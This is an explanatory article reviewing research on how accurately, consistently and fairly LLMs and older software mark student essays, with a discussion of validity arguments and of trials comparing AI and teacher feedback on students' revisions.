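A teacher can reduce the software's error for her own class by marking some of the essays herself, calculating how far the software's average is from hers, and shifting all its marks by that amount. A small sample gives most of the possible improvement. In the Brazilian data, ten human-marked essays reduced the models' typical error from 191 points to 167, and a hundred reduced it only to 160. Individual marks can still be wrong, because the correction moves every mark by the same amount. With a pass mark of 600, one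 harsh model wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After a correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the students still got the wrong result when judged against the human marks.

Applying the same correction to every score can also be unfair to students at either end of the scale. On two of four sets of American essays, the models tended to score weak writers relatively high and strong writers relatively low. One of the other sets did not show this pattern, and the other showed the reverse.

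Sunkavalli also tested for the halo effect, in which a marker's overall impression of an essay influences the marks for separate criteria, so that a fluent essay gets a high mark for evidence it doesn't contain. His planned comparison suggested that LLMs show a stronger halo effect than people. The result reversed when both marked the same essays using the same criteria, and he considers the question open. Asking for each criterion's mark in a separate request roughly halved the effect. The history teacher could try this with her three criteria.

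### Laboratory reports

Laboratory reports mix prose with equations, graphs and tables, which software can misread before it starts marking. In *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports*, Abreu, Stari and Martí (2026) describe using OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, on students' reports from a university physics course. They conclude that the AI's scores were not interchangeable with teachers' grades, even when both used the same mark scheme.

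One reason was that some of the students' work never reached the model. When software converts a PDF into something an LLM can process, it may drop a minus sign, lose the units or scramble a table. The model can then mark a version without the correct equation the student wrote. A better model doesn't fix this by itself, because it can only reason about the material it receives.

Abreu and colleagues suggest how much a teacher should rely on the AI for each of the usual parts of a report. They consider the statement of objectives the safest part to delegate, after a general look. They suggest that the teacher check formulas in the theory section by hand, concentrate on calculations, units, graphs and uncertainties in the data analysis, and use the overall score only as a rough guide. They also recommend asking the model to quote the passage behind each score and to report when it can't read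 something. These are practical lessons from one group's experience, and the article gives no agreement figures to compare with those for essays.

### Marking the same work twice

Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, measured how much an LLM's marks vary between runs by having GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mark 70 handwritten exams 100 times each, at two temperature settings. The smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, gave more consistent marks, particularly at the lower temperature, but agreed less well with the human markers when neither model had sample answers. Software that a company advertises as consistent may therefore still disagree with instructors.

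Based on the variance Sunkavalli reports for the Brazilian essays, rerunning the same model on the same essay produced a standard deviation (a typical distance from that model's average) of about 43 points in 1,000. That is about 4 marks in 100, enough to decide a borderline student's place in the advanced history class. He used a temperature of 0.7, which added to the variation. At a temperature of 0, the cheaper models became much steadier, and one gave identical marks every time.

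Setting a model's temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee consistent marking. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-oss-120b each marked 180 graduate students' reports three times at that setting. Grok's rankings were moderately consistent from run to run, while GPT-oss-120b's consistency was poor. The researchers also tested whether the models could identify the 29 reports that teaching assistants had graded B or lower. The bottom 40% of a random ranking would contain about 12 of them. Grok's contained 14 to 16, and GPT-oss-120b's contained 9 to 14. Only one assistant graded each report, so some of the 29 may not have deserved their low grades, but the results still give little reason for confidence in either model.

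They also found that Grok's marks shifted significantly when it marked 50 of the reports one after another in the same chat, with the previous ones still there, compared with when it marked each report in a new chat. A teacher would therefore do better to open a new chat for each essay than to paste 30 into one, though a single chat is the obvious choice when she is busy.

Running the software several times and averaging the marks makes them more consistent, but not more accurate. If a model marks 150 points too harshly, the average of ten runs will also be about 150 points too low. In the Brazilian study, the choice of model accounted for about 17% of the variation in marks, while differences between repeat runs accounted for about 8%. A school therefore has more to gain from checking which model it uses than from running the same model again.

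Updates change the marks too. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark for Brazilian essays by 133 points. A school that marked one year's essays with the old version and the next year's with the new one could wrongly conclude that its students' writing had become much worse. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli examined. A school can do that only while the old version is still available, and one provider withdrew a model in the middle of his study.

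### How well human markers agree

Human markers are inconsistent too, so it would be unfair to compare software with a perfect marker. Williamson notes that the more freedom a question gives students, the harder it tends to be to mark consistently. Olivos and colleagues cite research in which people marked differently before and after lunch, and became less consistent over long sessions. This inconsistency also affects the agreement figures for software, because even flawless software would disagree with a human marker whenever the human made a mistake.

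The fairest test is whether software comes as close to a trained marker as a second trained marker does. Sunkavalli ran this test on 1,400 American school essays, each marked independently by two trained markers. The two markers' scores had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the essay question. The best LLM for each question had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.69 with one of the markers, and on one question its scores correlated more strongly with that marker's than the second marker's did.

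The two human raters were about equally strict, with averages that differed by about 1% of the scale. All 11 LLMs in this part of the study were harsher than the raters on every question, by an average of 12% to 31% of the scale. The best LLM had a smaller typical error than the second rater on only one of the four questions. When the pass mark on one question was set at 4 out of 6, the first rater failed essays that the second would have passed in 4% of all cases. The median figure for the LLMs, before any correction, was 66%.

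*Can AI Grade Like a Human?* (2025) compared an AI system with two human raters on 91 essays from university teacher-training courses in Greece. The two raters' marks had an intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of marks match, of 0.884 out of a possible 1. The AI system's marks matched theirs much less closely.

These human pairs, however, probably agree more closely than two history teachers at different schools would, because they have trained and practised with the same mark scheme. The teachers' marks in Page's experiment also correlated less closely than those of Sunkavalli's raters. So software that falls short of a trained pair might still match the marking that many students get now. Testing this would require comparing the software's marks, and those of ordinary teachers working under ordinary conditions, with a careful panel's marks for the same essays.

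Texas uses software to mark written answers on its state tests and refers some of them to people. *Texas used AI to grade its statewide test* (2026), from the conservative news outlet Blaze Media, reports that families requested 64,489 rescores in 2026, up from 21,620 the year before. About 13,300 of the rescored answers, roughly one in five, received higher scores, and none received lower ones. Of the errors found, 58% came from the AI and 42% from human markers.

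Those shares don't show which marker was worse, because they don't account for how many answers each one marked. The one-in-five figure also doesn't apply to the whole state, because families asked for rescores when they had reason to doubt the result.

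## Why is agreement with human markers not enough?

Software can closely match human marks and still be a bad way to mark. Its method may be unfair to some students or stop working once students know about it, and the human marks may themselves be wrong. Testing specialists treat these as problems of validity, the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a mark. A test is therefore valid only for particular interpretations and uses. The same essay marks could be good enough for deciding what to teach next week but not for deciding who gets into the advanced class.

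### From an essay to a place in the advanced class

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, proposed treating validity as an argument. Whoever relies on a mark spells out the steps from the student's answer to the decision, then looks for evidence for and against each step. The student who got 60 for the League of Nations essay missed the advanced class with a course total of 58.8, and the school reached that decision in three steps. It inferred from the answer that the essay deserved 60 under the mark scheme. It inferred from the mark that the student generally explains historical events about that well, and would have got a similar mark for an essay on the causes of the First World War. It then inferred from that ability that the student wasn't ready for the advanced class.

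Any of these inferences can fail while the others hold. The teacher might mark the essay perfectly, but the student might have revised the League of Nations the night before and know little else. Or the marks might measure ability in history quite well, but students with 58.8 might still do fine in the advanced class when admitted.

Software takes over only the inference from answer to mark, but an error there affects everything after it. If the software gives too much credit for fluent English, the marks measure fluency as well as history. They then predict less well how a student would do on other history questions, and fluent students get places ahead of better historians. Agreement with a human marker is evidence only about the inference from answer to mark, and it is good evidence only if the human marks were sound.

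### What a developer would have to show

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, turned this kind of argument into a list of checks for marking software. The checks cover five areas, one of which is agreement with human markers. (David Williamson, the lead author, is not the Joanna Williamson who wrote the Ofqual paper.)

| Area | What the developer checks |
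|---|---|
| Construct | Whether the software's scoring fits the skill the test should measure, the task and the mark scheme |
| Human scores | How good the human marking was, how closely the software matches it, and whether the match is worse than between two people |
| Independent measures | Whether the software's marks relate as they should to other evidence, such as the rest of the test or results elsewhere |
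| Generalisability | Whether the marks hold up across other questions and other versions of the test |
| Use and consequences | Whether decisions become more or less accurate, and what the change does to students and teaching |

To test for fairness, the developer repeats most of the statistical checks for each relevant group of students. Williamson and colleagues wrote the framework mainly for software that marks alongside a person, and they suggest stricter criteria for software that marks alone.

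A marking engine that passes these checks on one test may not pass them on another. For this reason, Bennett and Zhang (2015), quoted in Williamson's paper for Ofqual, argue that an engine can be validated only for a particular purpose, type of task and population of students. If a company shows the history teacher good results on American tenth-graders' persuasive essays, she still doesn't know how well its product will mark history essays by a class in which several students are learning English.

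How much an AI scorer needs rechecking on new questions or students is an empirical question. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested an LLM fine-tuned on only 480 essays answering two questions from the TOEFL test of English. Its agreement with human scores varied little across eight new questions (a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.68 to 0.73), so a developer might not need new evidence for every question of the same kind. But Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, found signs that the gap between human marks and those of DistilBERT, a smaller and older language model, depended on the essay's topic. A new question of a familiar type probably needs less checking than a new population of students, and Gayed's results for different groups of writers, described below, also suggest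 this.

### The same marks for different reasons

A school could predict its students' history marks from their previous year's English grades. The predictions might agree fairly well with the teacher's marks, since students who do well in one subject tend to do well in the other, but nobody would accept them as marking because they aren't based on the students' history essays.

Marking software may rely on features of an essay that only correlate with quality. Page's commas and word lengths are the clearest example. In 2013, David Williamson distinguished four claims a developer might make: that software predicts the mark a person would give, complements human marking by measuring some qualities better and others worse, replicates human marking with all its faults, or improves on it. He argued that agreement alone supports only the claim to predict.

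It is harder to check what newer software bases its marks on, because nobody chooses its features. Dorsey and colleagues, cited by Joanna Williamson, say that scoring engines typically evaluate only a small part of a test's definition of good writing. Williamson adds that, without further tests, nobody could tell whether a model had based its mark on only the first half of an essay.

As a further test, Debelak and Ziegler suggest altering an essay and marking it again. A few typing errors should barely change a mark for overall quality, but many errors, or damage to the essay's structure, should lower it. They also have the software mark the odd-numbered and even-numbered sentences separately, to see whether two samples of the same student's writing get similar marks. DistilBERT did reasonably well on these tests, with consistency between the halves of 0.77 to 0.92 after adjusting for their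 shorter length. The tests can catch software that overreacts to spelling. They are less useful for checking whether it can follow an argument about collective security, because no one can add a weak argument to an essay as mechanically as a typing error.

### Length, style and writing for the software

Longer essays often get higher scores from both human markers and software. This may be harmless while students write naturally, since those with more to say tend to write more. But length can mislead when a student makes a good case in 400 words or pads a poor one to 900.

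LLMs may be less prone to this than older software. *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* found no bias towards longer answers, or towards answers GPT had written, when GPT-4 ranked student answers by quality. But language models can be easy to fool in other ways. Williamson cites work by Lottridge and colleagues that compared an older feature-based engine with engines built on BERT, an early language model. The BERT engines more often gave undeservedly high scores to essays with shuffled words, essays on the wrong topic, and on-topic nonsense written in complicated language.

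Software can also mark students down for things a human reader would ignore. Students who used MI Write, a program for practising writing, complained that it lowered their scores because of their characters' names and treated properly cited text as plagiarism, according to *A Latent Dirichlet Allocation approach to understanding students’ perceptions*. The students may be wrong about the causes, but a developer could test both complaints by changing the names and the citations.

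Once students know what the software rewards, some will write to match it. Williamson and colleagues thought most research had wrongly ignored this. Tests on essays written for human readers may overstate how well the software works, because students who expect a machine to mark their work will focus on whatever it can measure. The TOEFL essays in Gayed's study date from 2006 and 2007, when no test-taker could have been writing for an LLM.

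Students can adapt their writing to an automated marker without cheating. If bland, well-organised paragraphs score well, sensible students will learn to write them, and sensible teachers may start to teach them. Students have always learned what human examiners like too, but a school's students meet many human readers with different preferences, while a single model could mark every practice essay they write for years.

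FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes a 2012 study of e-rater, an ETS program that tended to give TOEFL essays by students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human readers did. One suggested reason is that some students had memorised well-structured paragraphs, which human readers noticed had little to do with the question.

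### Accuracy for different groups of students

High agreement across a whole year group can hide poor accuracy for some of its students. In the best-known study of this with an LLM, *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024), Johnson and Zhang had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark 13,121 argumentative essays that American students in grades 8 to 12 had written between 2015 and 2019. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o received the same mark scheme, but no sample essays or information about the students.

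GPT-4o's average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the human raters. White, Black and Hispanic students each scored about 0.9 of a point lower with GPT-4o. Asian American students' average fell from 4.3 to 3.2, a drop the researchers estimated was about a quarter of a point larger than for the other groups. A teacher who added 0.9 to every mark would have corrected the overall average, but Asian American students would still have received lower marks than the human raters gave them.

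Johnson and Zhang couldn't say why this happened. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o almost never gave full marks, awarding three sixes where the raters awarded 732. Asian American students wrote the strongest essays on average, so this probably lowered their marks more than other students'. If that is the whole explanation, GPT-4o undermarked strong writers of every background, which is still unfair but isn't a penalty on ethnicity. The other possible explanation is that GPT-4o responded to features of the writing that go along with ethnicity. In the same research, it predicted a writer's ethnicity better than it predicted the essay's score, and whatever it used to do so seemed to be connected with the unfair marks.

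The direction of the error also depends on the software. FutureEd reports that an experimental BERT system from a 2021 coding competition gave Asian American students higher marks for reading comprehension answers than human markers did. E-rater had also given many test-takers from East Asia higher marks than human markers did. A general claim that "AI is biased against" a particular group is therefore no use to a teacher, who needs to know about the model she is using.

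Gayed's study, the largest recent one, covers 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages, which human raters had scored as low, medium or high. The model put 78% of the essays in the same band as the human raters and was almost never off by two bands. Within each band, though, it scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.2 to 0.3 of a point higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. It put about 52% of the European-language speakers' low-band essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian-language speakers'.

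Gayed offers two explanations for the difference between the model's scores for German and Japanese speakers, but can't tell which is right. The model may respond to sentence patterns or typical errors that come from a writer's first language, which would be bias. Or the score bands may be too broad. "Medium" covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5, so if the German speakers in it mostly deserved 3.5 and the Japanese speakers 2.5, the difference in the model's scores would be justified.

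His figures give the innocent explanation some support, since a group with more strong writers would probably also have more essays near the top of each band. The raters put 61% of German speakers' essays and 58% of Hindi speakers' in the high band, and the model scored both groups above the average for their band. They put only 17% of Japanese speakers' essays and 23% of Korean speakers' there, and the model scored both groups below the average for their band. The other languages roughly follow this pattern, though it doesn't rule out bias. The raters' original half-point scores would help to settle the question, but they aren't in the public data.

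Other researchers have varied what the model is told about the student. In an experiment by Warr, described in the review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 tended to give identical writing lower scores when the prompt mentioned a low-income background or a struggling school. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a conference paper from March 2026, found the opposite when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 marked personal writing by 652 teenagers. Adding demographic details raised marks by about two points out of 100 on average. The rise was significant for white, Hispanic, mixed-race and transgender students but not for Black or Asian students. The researchers invented the students' family income and religion, which the original data lacked, so the results for those details are only suggestive.

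A teacher can avoid both problems by leaving such details out, but an essay can still reveal a lot about its writer. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that writing style can stand in for a student's background even when the prompt never mentions it. The harshness towards grammar that Kucia and colleagues found could have a similar effect. In a class where some students are learning English, a model that is harsh on grammar will lower their marks more than their classmates', even if the teacher only cares about the history.

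All these comparisons use human marks as the standard, but those marks may be wrong. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* notes that human raters gave Asian and Pacific Islander students slightly higher scores than Black students even after anti-bias training. The gap could reflect unequal schooling, rater bias, or both. If rater bias caused part of the gap, software that matched the raters perfectly would reproduce that bias and still pass every fairness check in this section.

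### Does the validity argument show that a person should mark?

People who cite validity as a reason for keeping human markers usually leave some of the argument unstated. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody should rely on a mark for a serious decision without good evidence that it means what they take it to mean.
2. Agreement with human markers isn't good enough evidence by itself.
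3. Nobody has gathered the other evidence for this software on this exam.
4. There is good enough evidence for human marks on this exam.
5. So a person should do the marking.

The demand for good evidence is hard to reject, although how much evidence is enough depends on the decision. Agreement with human markers is still the most important single piece of evidence for most marking software, and very low agreement would be a reason to stop. But high agreement isn't enough, because software can agree closely with human markers and still have any of the problems described above.

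Some AI marking systems have been tested for more than agreement with human markers, and those that haven't still could be. A large exam body could run all five of the 2012 checks if it were willing to pay for them. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, researchers trained language models on experts' ratings of applicants' essays for qualities such as leadership and perseverance, then evaluated the approach in a national dataset of more than 300,000 college applications. Besides comparing the models' scores with the experts', they tested whether the models could tell the qualities apart, whether the scores predicted later outcomes, and whether the results held across demographic groups. They reported good results on all of these tests. Judging leadership from a paragraph about a sports team is very different from marking history, but a history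 exam body could run the same kinds of tests.

The weakest premise is that there is good evidence for human marks. Bennett and Zhang thought it unlikely that an exam body could give a clear yes to every question about the validity of its human marking, and it might not even know the answers. Few schools have any evidence that their marks are valid. The history teacher has never checked whether her marks predict how students do in the advanced class, or whether she marks fluent writers too generously. If she rejects an AI tool because no one has validated it for her class, she can't assume that her own marks are valid there either.

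Showing that examiners are unreliable weakens the case for marking software if the main evidence for the software is that it agrees with them. In guidance for ETS, which Williamson summarises, McCaffrey and colleagues point out that when developers use human marks as the yardstick, the evidence for those marks limits the evidence for the software.

So the software's lack of validation doesn't show that a person must mark. The school is still comparing two methods that both need evidence, and it might reasonably use both or set a different kind of test. The argument for human marking needs a better reason to prefer people while the evidence on both sides is incomplete, and there are a few possibilities.

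Bennett and Zhang's reason is that people understand what they read and computers, "at least as yet", cannot. That was easier to say in 2015, and researchers still disagree over whether LLMs understand text. A school doesn't have to settle the question, because it can check whether the marks vary as they would if the marker had followed the argument. Understanding also helps only when the marker uses it, and an examiner may not by her ninetieth script of the day.

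Another reason, from Victor Lee of Stanford (quoted by Peetz Stephens), is that AI doesn't know students' circumstances. This is a good reason to involve a teacher when the school decides who needs help or who would thrive in the advanced class, but a poor one for human marking in a public exam, where the examiner doesn't know the students either and fairness depends on ignoring who they are.

A more convincing reason is that exam bodies have designed their safeguards around the mistakes human examiners are known to make. They train examiners, monitor their marks, and let students have work looked at again. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure similarly argues that courts exist partly to correct the failings of individual judges. Exam bodies could build equivalent safeguards for software, but mostly haven't yet. This reason is much weaker for an ordinary classroom, where one teacher marks alone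 and nobody monitors her.

### Could software be more valid than a person?

The strongest case for software accepts that human marks are the starting point and claims that software can do better than any single marker. Suppose a hundred examiners marked each essay, and call their average the consensus. If the marks of any two examiners correlate at 0.64, and their errors are independent, each examiner's marks correlate with the consensus at about √0.64 = 0.80. Now suppose the software's marks correlate with a typical examiner's at 0.68. Its correlation with the consensus is then about 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85, which is better than the examiner's own. In general:

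software's correlation with consensus ≈ software's correlation with one examiner ÷ √(correlation between two examiners)

So if software agrees with an examiner better than a second examiner would, it ranks essays closer to the consensus than a single examiner does. The figures here are invented, but the best LLM in Sunkavalli's study met that condition on one of the four American essay questions. Since most students' essays get one marker, software this good would be an improvement for them, at least in ranking essays.

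Another advantage of an LLM is that it has no record of how students behaved in class. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, a report on randomised trials in 2023 and 2024, found that AI grades differed very little on average from instructors'. It argues that human judgement drifts with fatigue and favouritism, while a prompt can be run again on the same answer, but the trials didn't measure fatigue or favouritism. Software is also much easier to test than an examiner. A developer can change the name on an essay, or correct its spelling, and have it marked again a thousand times, whereas an examiner would remember the essay.

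The main objection is that examiners can agree on a mark and still misjudge the quality of the history in an essay. If nearly all examiners are a little too impressed by fluent prose, averaging the marks of a hundred of them doesn't remove that bias, and software trained to match them learns it. The software would reduce the examiners' random errors but keep the ones they share.

Software also makes errors of its own, and these can affect every script it marks. When two examiners disagree, the cause is usually a quirk of one of them, which affects only the scripts that person marks. If 1,000 examiners mark 300 scripts each and one of them dislikes essays that begin with a quotation, at most 300 students are at risk. If a single model marks all the scripts and marks down the same kind of essay, every student who opened with a quotation loses marks, and there is no second opinion to reveal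 the error.

Software is only partly consistent, since an LLM's marks can change between repeat runs and after updates. An exam body could also get closer to the consensus by paying a second examiner, without introducing a new kind of error, but this rarely happens because it costs more. The case for software is therefore much stronger when it would replace one tired marker than when it would replace two careful ones.

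### A practice exercise and a certificate

Bennett and Zhang say the evidence should be strongest where the stakes are highest and where the software's mark counts for most of the result. If they are right, the validity argument supports different rules for different kinds of work.

There is little reason to insist on a human mark for a practice exercise. A student who gets 52 for a draft that deserved 60 loses nothing permanent and can ask the teacher about it. Several researchers who were cautious about exams accepted this use even with older models. Tamara Tate of the University of California, Irvine, who compared ChatGPT with people on 1,800 history and English essays, told The Hechinger Report that it was "roughly speaking, probably as good as an average busy teacher" but not yet accurate enough for a high-stakes test or an essay that affects a final grade. The effect on students' writing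 deserves attention, because practice is where they will learn which writing the software scores highly. A teacher can check for this effect by comparing a few essays from the start of term with a few from the end.

An exam body that wanted software to mark a certificate exam alone would need evidence from that qualification. The evidence would have to cover each main group of students, work close to the grade boundaries, and students who knew a machine would be marking them. In a 2024 validity study that Williamson recommends as a model, Casabianca and colleagues judged the evidence for GPT-4's marks on a high-stakes writing test too weak for reporting results unless people or e-rater also scored the essays. Newer models may agree with examiners more closely, but agreement is only one part of the evidence needed.

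Collecting the evidence can also cost more than automated marking saves. England's exams use new questions each session, and Schneider and colleagues recommend checking the software's accuracy on every exam, so people would have to mark some of the scripts first. Until an exam body has gathered that evidence, the validity argument supports keeping human judgement in marking that counts towards certificates. It doesn't show that people must mark every script, or that human marks should be exempt from the same checks.

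The essay that counts for 40% of a course grade has consequences for students, but the history teacher's class of 30 is too small for the kind of research an exam body could do. Suppose four of them are learning English, and the software's marks typically differ from hers by about 8 marks in either direction. The average difference for those four would be uncertain by roughly 8 ÷ √4 = 4 marks, so she couldn't tell from her own class if the software were taking three marks off each of them for their English. She would have to rely on someone else's evidence from similar students, or read those essays herself.

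## Does AI feedback help students as much as a teacher's?

Students revise a draft about as well after comments from an LLM as after comments from a teacher. It is much less certain whether they write better next time, because few researchers have checked and their results conflict. Students also seem a little more motivated when they know a teacher has read their work, though not in every study.

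### When a wrong comment does little harm

Suppose the history teacher uses an LLM to comment on the week-five drafts, and one student gets a suggestion to explain why the absence of the United States weakened the League, which she already did in her third paragraph. She knows her own essay, so she can ignore the comment and still revise before she is graded. If the software marks her final essay too low, she may not notice, and she can't hand it in again. The teachers in the Washington pilot therefore had some reason to be more relaxed about AI comments than AI scores.

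Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, cite a study in which students received comments on their academic writing without knowing who had written them. The students rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and less than 20% of the instructors'.

A student can only reject a bad comment if she can see what is wrong with it. An LLM might tell her to add that the League of Nations collapsed because the United States left in 1935, when the United States never joined. A student who knows this will ignore the advice, but one who doesn't may put it in her essay and repeat it in the exam. Such errors therefore do the most harm to the students who know least. They are not rare in subjects with right answers. Lu and colleagues review one study that found mistakes in half of the maths-tutoring dialogues it examined, and another in which reviewers rejected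 30% of ChatGPT's algebra hints for low quality. These results come from models that are now old, but a newer model's mistakes may be harder for a student to spot.

*AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) reports an experiment by Mei Tan and Lena Phalen at Stanford, who asked four models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders and varied the description of the writer. For one essay, a model advised a "high-achieving" student to address counterarguments. When the description changed to a struggling writer, it corrected the spelling and rewrote an unclear sentence. The struggling writer couldn't question the lack of better advice, because she wouldn't know the model could give it.

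### An economics course with AI-drafted comments

Many of these errors should disappear if a person checks every comment before a student sees it. Lu and colleagues tested this in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan between January and April 2025. The course had 354 students and 11 teaching assistants, each responsible for one section. Students wrote two essays, one analysing a policy (such as a tax on farmers' water use) and one explaining a market failure in a recent news story. For each essay, they submitted a draft, received comments and handed in a revised version. The teaching assistants used the researchers' program, FeedbackWriter, on 1,366 drafts and final essays.

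The mark schemes were long lists of specific points, about 35 per essay. For each point, the program made a series of requests to GPT-4o:

1. It asked for every sentence in which the student tried to address the point, and highlighted those sentences on the assistant's screen.
2. It asked whether the student had met the point. GPT-4o had to give its reason before its verdict, and could answer yes only if everything required was present and correct.
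3. It asked for a comment, which was praise if the student had met the point and otherwise a hint that didn't give away the answer.

For example, one point was that buyers and sellers both bear the burden of a tax. The AI suggested that a student who had discussed only the buyers ask who bears the burden and think about both sides of the market.

The assistants could move the highlighting, reverse the verdict (which swapped the praise for a hint, or vice versa), ask for a new comment, or use one the instructor had supplied from earlier semesters. They could also edit either kind of comment or write their own. The comment box started empty, so students saw only what an assistant chose to put there.

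They used this freedom, according to the logs. About half of their 6,121 comments came from the AI and another 22% from the instructor's stock, and they reversed 11.3% of the AI's verdicts. They also added hints where the AI's were too vague. When one student called oat milk and almond milk "substitutes" but the mark scheme required "substitutes in consumption", the assistant kept the AI's comment and added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

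Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the assistants, with their sections, to use either FeedbackWriter or the same screen without AI suggestions. Both groups had the same mark scheme and the instructor's old comments, and they swapped for the second essay. The average score rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the final one with AI suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, the researchers estimated the advantage of AI suggestions at 5 percentage points, which is about two extra points on the mark scheme, or half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.50).

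That estimate may be too high because Lu and colleagues scored the essays with the same GPT-4o method that had suggested the comments. They chose it partly because the assistants' own marks varied so much. Students in the AI group had received hints about the points GPT-4o had marked as missing, so they had a better chance of scoring well with GPT-4o in particular. An expert who spent more than 13 hours on 60 of the essays agreed with the software on 84.6% of the points, but that overall figure doesn't show whether the software's errors favoured one group.

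The assistants took about as long with the AI as without it, because they checked its suggestions one by one and edited many of them. Students did get more feedback, an average of 286 words per essay instead of 157. In interviews, all the assistants called the suggestions time-saving, and one said that the work was "much quicker with the AI". Their impressions didn't match the logs, which is another reason for caution about teachers' survey estimates of the hours they save.

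A school that copied the system might get weaker results. The assistants had all earned an A or A+ in the course and trained for a semester in giving feedback, and the instructors worked with the researchers for months to make the mark schemes precise enough for GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues expect the approach to work less well where nobody can reduce quality to a shared list, and the League of Nations essay is closer to that case than to the course they studied.

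### AI comments that nobody edited

Teachers who want to save time will be more interested in sending AI comments straight to students. Liu and Shi tested this in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, published on 30 October 2026. They randomly assigned 312 first-year students at one university to receive AI comments, a teacher's comments, or only a general request to review their essay. They analysed the 287 who finished the revision and passed an attention check.

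Each student spent 45 minutes writing an essay of about 400 words for or against a compulsory university course in AI. A week later the students received comments on paper and had 15 minutes to read them, then 40 minutes to revise. The researchers generated the AI comments with Qwen2.5-27B-Instruct, which they ran on their own server, and didn't edit them. One instructor wrote all the teacher's comments, taking about 15 minutes per essay. The two sets of comments were almost the same length. Two raters who didn't know which kind of comments a student had received then scored the revised essays out of 100.

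After adjustment for the first draft and other differences, the averages were 54.7 with AI comments, 54.6 with the teacher's and 48.3 with neither. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so a gap of 0.1 doesn't by itself show that the two kinds of comment work equally well. Liu and Shi therefore decided beforehand to treat any difference smaller than 0.35 of a standard deviation, or 3.72 marks, as unimportant. The differences that fitted their data reasonably well ranged from 2.43 marks in the teacher's favour to 2.68 in the AI's. That whole range fell inside the margin, so they called the two equivalent. With a margin of 0.25 of a standard deviation (about 2.66 marks), part of the range would have fallen outside. The result rules out a large difference between the AI and this teacher, but not one of two marks.

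The revised essays scored lower than the first drafts, by an average of about 13 marks without comments and about 7 with either kind of comment. Liu and Shi suggest that students ran out of time when they tried to restructure their essays, and had little reason to try hard because their course credit didn't depend on quality. The comments therefore limited the decline, but they may have a different effect on students who revise at home for a grade.

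The study design also removed the AI's main practical advantage, which is speed. The researchers generated its comments on the day students wrote the essays, then held them for a week so that both groups received comments at the same time. In a class where students usually wait two or three weeks, or get no comments on drafts at all, AI comments might help more than they did in this study.

### Better drafts and lasting learning

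A student can improve a draft by following instructions without learning anything she could use in another essay. To check for this, Lu and colleagues gave an optional quiz the day after each final draft was due. Students who had received AI-assisted comments averaged 59% and the others averaged 56%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. It probably arose because more of the comparison group's scores came from the second quiz, on which students scored about 35 points lower. Students with better final drafts tended to score higher on the quiz, but the AI-assisted comments made no measurable difference to quiz scores, possibly because each essay gave students only one chance to practise each idea.

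Han and Wang (2026), in *Revising with Humans and AI*, tested whether comments on old essays helped students write a new one, and found that a teacher's comments helped more than AI comments. They followed 109 Chinese university students in three English classes for six weeks. One class revised two essays using a teacher's comments, another used AI comments both times, and the third had the teacher's comments first and the AI's second. In the last week, all the students wrote a new essay.

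| Average score | Teacher's comments | AI comments | Teacher's, then AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay, revised | 75.1 | 84.6 | 78.0 |
| Second essay, revised | 76.1 | 84.8 | 83.4 |
| New essay | 82.6 | 79.0 | 77.0 |

The AI's comments produced better revisions, but the teacher's class wrote the best new essays. Han and Wang think this is because a student can use a long, detailed list of problems to fix a draft without much thought, but has to understand a comment to apply it to a new essay.

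This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Han and Wang compared whole classes without randomising the students, so other differences between the classes could have affected the new essays. They also relied on scores from marking software that no person checked. The third class fits the explanation poorly too. Its students had the teacher's comments once and still wrote slightly worse new essays than those who never had them, although that difference could easily be chance.

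A meta-analysis by Kaliisa and colleagues of 41 studies comparing AI and human feedback found no significant overall difference in learning performance (described in Morris and Maes, 2026, *Same Feedback, Different Source*). But the results varied a great deal from study to study, so the meta-analysis doesn't settle the matter either.

### Does it matter that someone paid attention?

Liu and Shi found that students were more motivated after a teacher's comments than after an AI's, even though their essays were equally good. On a seven-point scale, students' interest in the writing task averaged 5.16 with the teacher's comments, 4.90 with the AI's and 4.61 with neither (d = 0.31 between teacher and AI). Both groups found their comments equally useful, but the teacher's group agreed more strongly with statements such as that the feedback made them feel someone cared about their writing (4.65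 versus 4.12).

Victor Lee's point is that feedback shows a student that somebody paid attention. On this view, students try harder when they believe a person has read their work, and software can't give them that belief. A school that replaced a teacher's comments with equally good ones from software would then lose a benefit that doesn't show up in the next draft.

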